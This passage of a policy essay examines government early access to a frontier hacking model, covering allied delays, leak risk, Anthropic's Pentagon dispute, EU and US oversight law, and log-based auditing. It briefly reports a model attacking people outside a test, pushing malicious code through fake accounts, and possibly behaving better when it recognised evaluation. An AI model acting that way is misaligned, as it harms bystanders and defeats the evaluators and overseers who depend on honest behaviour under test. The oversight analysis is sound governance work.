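| Medium-sized ally finishes | 10 April | 24 April | 10 May |
| Small ally finishes | 5 April | 19 April | 5 May |
| Days exposed: large ally | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| Days exposed: medium-sized ally | 10 | 24 | 40 |
| Days exposed: small ally | 5 | 19 | 35 |

The delay hurts weaker allies most. It adds only four days of exposure for the large ally, which would have finished ten days early with same-day access. The other two are exposed for the full 14 extra days. The small ally never asked for the model, but the delay still hurts it because its warnings come from the large ally.

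The home government's own spies may also be a danger. Allies do spy on each other. In 2013 Der Spiegel reported, based on the Snowden documents, that the NSA had targeted Angela Merkel's phone. An ally that worries about this will care how long the NSA has the model before the ally's own defenders do. That gap is zero days under same-day access, 14 with the delay and 30 if the ally waits for the partners.

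A 14-day delay is worse for testing than for repairs. If the large ally's testers start on 15 March and spend two weeks on elicitation, as UK AISI did in one experiment, they will have two days left before the partners receive the model. That is not enough time for one round of repair. CAISI could save them some of this time by sharing its tools, but they would still have missed the period when the developer can change the most.

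Shortening the delay to seven days would remove the large ally's exposure and cut the others' to 17 and 12 days. It would also give American defenders a week alone with the model. A sensible compromise is to let allied testers start on the same day, through the developer's servers, and make allied network defenders wait up to seven days. Same-day testing would not slow American repairs, but the United States would give up exclusive access and, with it, some protection against leaks.

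### More recipients and more leaks

Every extra government that uses a model is another possible source of a leak. Its staff may talk, its accounts may be stolen, and its intelligence service may have its own plans. Its tests can also go wrong. UK AISI was running the test in July 2026 when Mythos 5 attacked people outside it. The institute has since tightened its security and now states that test environments must prevent harm from models "regardless of whether they behave as expected" (UK AISI). American officials could reasonably have asked to see those changes before sending the institute another hacking model.

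The risk added by one more tester depends on how many organisations already have the model. If 100 American organisations have it, each with the 0.1% monthly chance of a breach assumed earlier for partner companies, the chance of at least one breach is 9.5% a month. Adding one allied institute with the same chance raises the total to 9.6%. If the institute is ten times as risky, perhaps because spies target it or because its version has fewer safeguards, the total is 10.4%. With ten such institutes, it is 18%. The objection is therefore weak when applied to one experienced ally and much stronger when applied to a whole network. Most members of such a network would do better to receive the findings instead of accounts.

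These figures concern misuse of an account. Theft of the weights is a separate risk, and giving an ally access adds little to that risk if its testers only send queries to the developer's servers. The developers' own security may be the greater weakness. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, told The Guardian that the companies' defences would not stop a hostile state from taking their models.

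Sharing access increases the risk of leaks, but another team may find what the first one missed. If two teams work independently and each has a 60% chance of finding a certain flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 84%. In practice the gain is smaller, because teams that use similar tools overlook similar things. Still, the o1 tests show that two competent institutes can get very different results from the same model.

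Investigators can also disagree about what a result means. UK AISI and Anthropic both investigated the Mythos 5 incident and found that model the most aggressive of those they tested. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being evaluated. If the models recognised the evaluation, the problem may have become harder to see rather than smaller. If only Anthropic had investigated, the public would have heard one explanation and had little reason to doubt it.

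A second tester also makes misuse riskier. If an agency finds a flaw in a mail server and keeps it secret, an ally with the same model may find the flaw and report it to the software's maker. Under the 60% figure, the agency would lose the use of the flaw more often than not, and might have to explain why its own testers never reported it.

This check works best when the second government is not a close intelligence partner of the first. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand belong to the Five Eyes, an alliance that shares signals intelligence. A British team that found the same flaw might pass it to GCHQ, which has its own reasons to keep the flaw secret and has long cooperated with the NSA. A French or Japanese team would be a better check on American misuse, but the US government is less likely to trust it with the model.

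## Enforcing the limits by contract, law and outside inspection

An ally that tests the same model may notice misuse, but it cannot make another government stop. Suppose an access agreement allows only testing, but an analyst at the agency with access borrows a tester's account to look for a way into a foreign ministry's mail server. The developer may see the requests if the model runs on its servers, but only the agency's own staff and inspectors can see them if the model runs on a classified network. The ministry will probably never find out. Anyone who does needs a way to stop the analyst, such as a contract the developer can enforce, a law, or an inspector whom the agency has to answer.

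### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Defense Department is the best public test of whether a developer can enforce its terms against a government. The dispute was about models the department already used rather than early access, but the NSA is part of the same department.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and from March 2025 the department used special versions called Claude Gov. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for this work were looser than those for ordinary customers. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but neither limit would have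 stopped an analyst from using Claude to break into a foreign ministry's computers.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two, because it thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI can do. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree or be declared a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security.

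Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business with it. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. In the supporting memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael called Anthropic a "hostile party". On 4 March, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close here".

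The department was reasonably concerned that the software might refuse to help during an operation. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Many people would also rather have elected officials than a company decide how the armed forces fight. But the department could have addressed both concerns by choosing another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

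### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so that it stops working as intended |
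| Ruling | 27 August, for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September, for the department by 2–1 |
| Designation | Set aside | Still in force |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a hearing beforehand. She found that the department had backed away from its main argument, that Anthropic could access a deployed model. She also stressed that the department was free to buy its AI elsewhere.

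The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but thought this irrelevant. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains each new version and the department cannot keep using old ones forever, so the company could build its restrictions into the next one. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions is not manipulating anything, and that whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

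On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the broader reading is the law for defence contractors. The trade association CCIA, which supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that this reading leaves contractors less certain of what counts as a risk.

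### What a developer can enforce

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit". If the department had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic would probably not have known, because it cannot see the department's prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores. Anthropic also cannot change a deployed model or shut it down.

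A developer can still ask how its model is used, but Anthropic's experience will discourage others from asking. One of its executives asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use, but Michael's memorandum still gave the question as one reason for calling the company a threat.

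Even if a developer proved that the government had broken their contract, an American court would usually award money rather than order the government to perform it. If the evidence is secret, the court may not decide the case at all. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), two companies claimed that the Navy had withheld stealth technology they needed to build an aircraft. The Supreme Court held that judges could not settle the claim without exposing state secrets, and left both sides where they had been before the lawsuit.

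A developer still has leverage through its next model. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that in May the administration was defending the designation in court while working out how to adopt Mythos. The NSA had been using Mythos since April, and it is unclear how the agency reconciled this with the designation. Anthropic could refuse the government's terms and the government would still want Mythos, because for a few months nobody else had a comparable hacking model.

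This bargaining power is greatest just before the developer hands over a model, so pre-release access is a better time to set terms than an ordinary contract renewal. The developer should settle the permitted purposes, what is logged and the end date before testers get access. It should also keep the model on its own servers where possible, so that it can suspend an account without going to court. If only one developer insists on these terms, a rival can undercut it. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. If all five developers with CAISI agreements asked for the same ban on operational use, officials would find it much harder to punish one of them.

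### What European law adds

A law can set limits that do not depend on one company's willingness to defend them. The EU's AI Act goes further in this direction than anything in the United States. The European Commission's powers to enforce it against developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026.

Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, if documents have not settled the matter, or to investigate risks that could cause harm across the Union. A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline. Article 78 requires officials to ask only for strictly necessary data, protect it, and delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. The June order, by contrast, does not define the permitted "use".

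A Commission official who used this access to attack a foreign ministry would therefore be acting outside the Act. The developer could also ask the EU's General Court to annul an overly broad access decision. The Commission has less temptation to misuse its access because it does not run its own foreign intelligence service.

The Act leaves national security to the member states, so it would not stop a French or German intelligence service from obtaining the same model by contract. The Commission may appoint outside experts to run an evaluation. They must be independent of AI developers, but the criteria do not mention intelligence services. The Act provides fines for developers that refuse access but no equivalent penalty for officials who misuse it.

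These limits also seem untested. By early December the Commission did not appear to have announced any evaluation under Article 92, and it reached its agreement on access to Mythos in June, before the powers took effect. It got that access by negotiating, though the prospect of compulsion may have helped.

### What Congress has and has not done

No bill in Congress appears to limit what federal agencies may do with a model they receive early. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would mainly impose duties on developers. They would have to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before deploying an advanced system, and the department could ask for code and model weights. That would give the government deeper access than the June order does.

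Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reports that some legislators attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy in August. Their criticism does not limit how agencies use their access to models. A short clause would do so by restricting access given for testing to that purpose and requiring agencies to report any exception to the intelligence committees within a few days. Intelligence officials would object that they may need a model urgently in a crisis. The clause would allow for that, as long as they reported the exception.

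### Who can see inside an agency

The NSA's inspector general is best placed to check compliance, because this official can read classified records, interview staff and compare the names of people who worked on a test with the names of those on a mission. The Defense Department's inspector general can also investigate the agency. The law lets the Secretary of Defense stop an audit of intelligence matters to protect national security, but the inspector general must then tell Congress within 30 days. Inspectors general are also easier to remove than they were meant to be. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Defense Department's. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

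By law, Congress's intelligence committees must be kept informed of intelligence activities, and its armed services committees must be notified of certain sensitive military cyber operations within 48 hours. Neither requirement explicitly covers how an agency obtained its tools. A committee might therefore learn that the NSA had read a ministry's mail but not that it had used a test account to do it. Committees also depend on what officials choose to tell them. When Hegseth notified them of the Anthropic designation, he did not describe any milder measures the department had considered, although the designation required him to find that none was reasonably available.

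Courts can force the government to disclose more, but only if somebody can sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and journalists who feared NSA surveillance could not sue because they could not show that it had affected them. A foreign ministry that does not know about a break-in has even less chance of suing. Anthropic could sue because Hegseth had announced his decision on social media. Its lawsuit made public Michael's memorandum and his friendly email, neither of which the government had released voluntarily.

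Even a court that supervises an agency directly can miss a violation for years. From 2006 a secret court let the NSA collect Americans' phone records, on condition that analysts searched only for numbers with a reasonable link to terrorism. The agency ran an automatic alert list against the incoming records, and in January 2009 only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on it had met that standard. The court learned of this when Justice Department lawyers noticed and reported the problem, more than two and a half years after the programme began. The NSA said that none of its staff had fully understood how the system worked. Evidently, an honest agency can break its own rules for years if nobody checks its logs against them.

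Logs are therefore the most useful evidence, provided the right person can read them. Even for a classified network, a developer could supply a sealed meter that counts tokens without recording their content. If the meter showed that a cyber team had used 5.3 billion tokens, but its test records accounted for only 4.8 billion, an inspector would know to ask about the other 500 million. That would be enough for five long attacks on a simulated network, or perhaps on a real one. An inspector could use Claude Gov's risk scores in a similar way. Anthropic cannot read them, but nothing technical prevents an inspector with the right clearance from reading them and investigating the highest first.

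Oversight also requires people to review the evidence. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarises an October report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found that the Pentagon's council on responsible AI had not met between late 2024 and August 2025, and that only three of ten authorised posts for this work were filled in February 2026. The auditors could establish this from meeting records and staff lists, and an audit of early access would need the same kind of evidence.

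### The unpublished framework

An inspector also needs to know the rules. An official cited in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) said the White House finished the framework required by the June order on time. Unnamed people told Forlini that officials went through it in Washington on 4 August with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. These people described it as a draft, so the text may have changed afterwards.

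The White House did not plan to publish the framework. Forlini could not establish whether officials withheld it to protect national security, to avoid comments from outside experts or for some other reason. Conner noted in October that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers, who has a copy, or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. An answer to the last question would have clarified Britain's position during its dispute with Washington. More than 25 organisations from the left and right have asked for the text, and a lawsuit has so far produced only fragments of it.

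A British case suggests that keeping safeguards secret can make a surveillance arrangement unlawful. In February 2015 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the intelligence agencies, ruled that GCHQ's arrangements for receiving communications collected by the NSA had been unlawful until late 2014. The arrangements had safeguards, but the public could not know what they were. The arrangements became lawful once the government disclosed a summary of the safeguards during the case. The tribunal was applying European human rights law, which does not bind the United States, but the case still shows that a government may not have to reveal much. The summary ran to a few paragraphs and named no targets or methods.

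To strengthen the order, the Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what each applicant does, and wants federally funded research centres to serve as outside assessors. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision on the assessments, much as they do when outside assessors test a cloud service before the government authorises it.

Both proposals are sensible, and the published criteria would cost almost nothing, but neither would limit what an agency does with a model once it has access. The research centres could help enforce such limits if the government also let them read the access logs and report to Congress, though a centre that depends on the Defense Department for funding might hesitate to accuse it of wrongdoing.

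### Ten questions for an auditor

An auditor should be able to answer each question below from records alone. The last column applies the questions to the American arrangement as of early December 2026, using only public information.

| Question | Record that answers it | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Have the main developers signed access agreements? | Signed agreements | Met: five with CAISI |
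| 2. Has the government published the terms of use? | The published text | Unmet |
| 3. Do the terms ban operational use of test access? | The clause on permitted uses | Unknown |
| 4. Does one office set the standard and another apply it? | The order and delegations of authority | Unmet, on the usual reading of the order |
| 5. Are all users on the test roster, and none on a mission roster? | Account lists and both rosters | Unknown |
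| 6. Did every account close on its end date? | Account closures and last logins | Unknown |
| 7. Do the logs account for all the computing used? | Session logs and token counts | Unknown |
| 8. Did findings reach the developer or software maker on time? | Dated reports and receipts | Unknown |
| 9. Has the government published its criteria for choosing partners? | The published criteria | Unmet |
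| 10. Has an outside inspector read the logs in the past year? | The inspector's dated report | Unknown |

The single "met" is generous. The CAISI agreements exist, but they don't show any of the terms on which the NSA receives a model. Unnamed people say the framework requires user logs, but those logs would not be enough to answer question 7.

An "unknown" is not evidence of misuse. The agencies may have good answers to all six questions, and some of the records would have to stay secret. But officials could answer question 3 by publishing one clause, and an inspector general could answer question 10 by publishing a date. For questions 5 to 8, the government could release yearly totals, such as the number of accounts that stayed open too long, without helping attackers.

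An auditor with time for only two questions should ask questions 5 and 7. The analyst who borrowed an account on 12 March would probably pass the roster check, because the account belonged to a real tester. But the request for a ministry's mail server would still be in the session log, and the tokens it used would not match any planned test.
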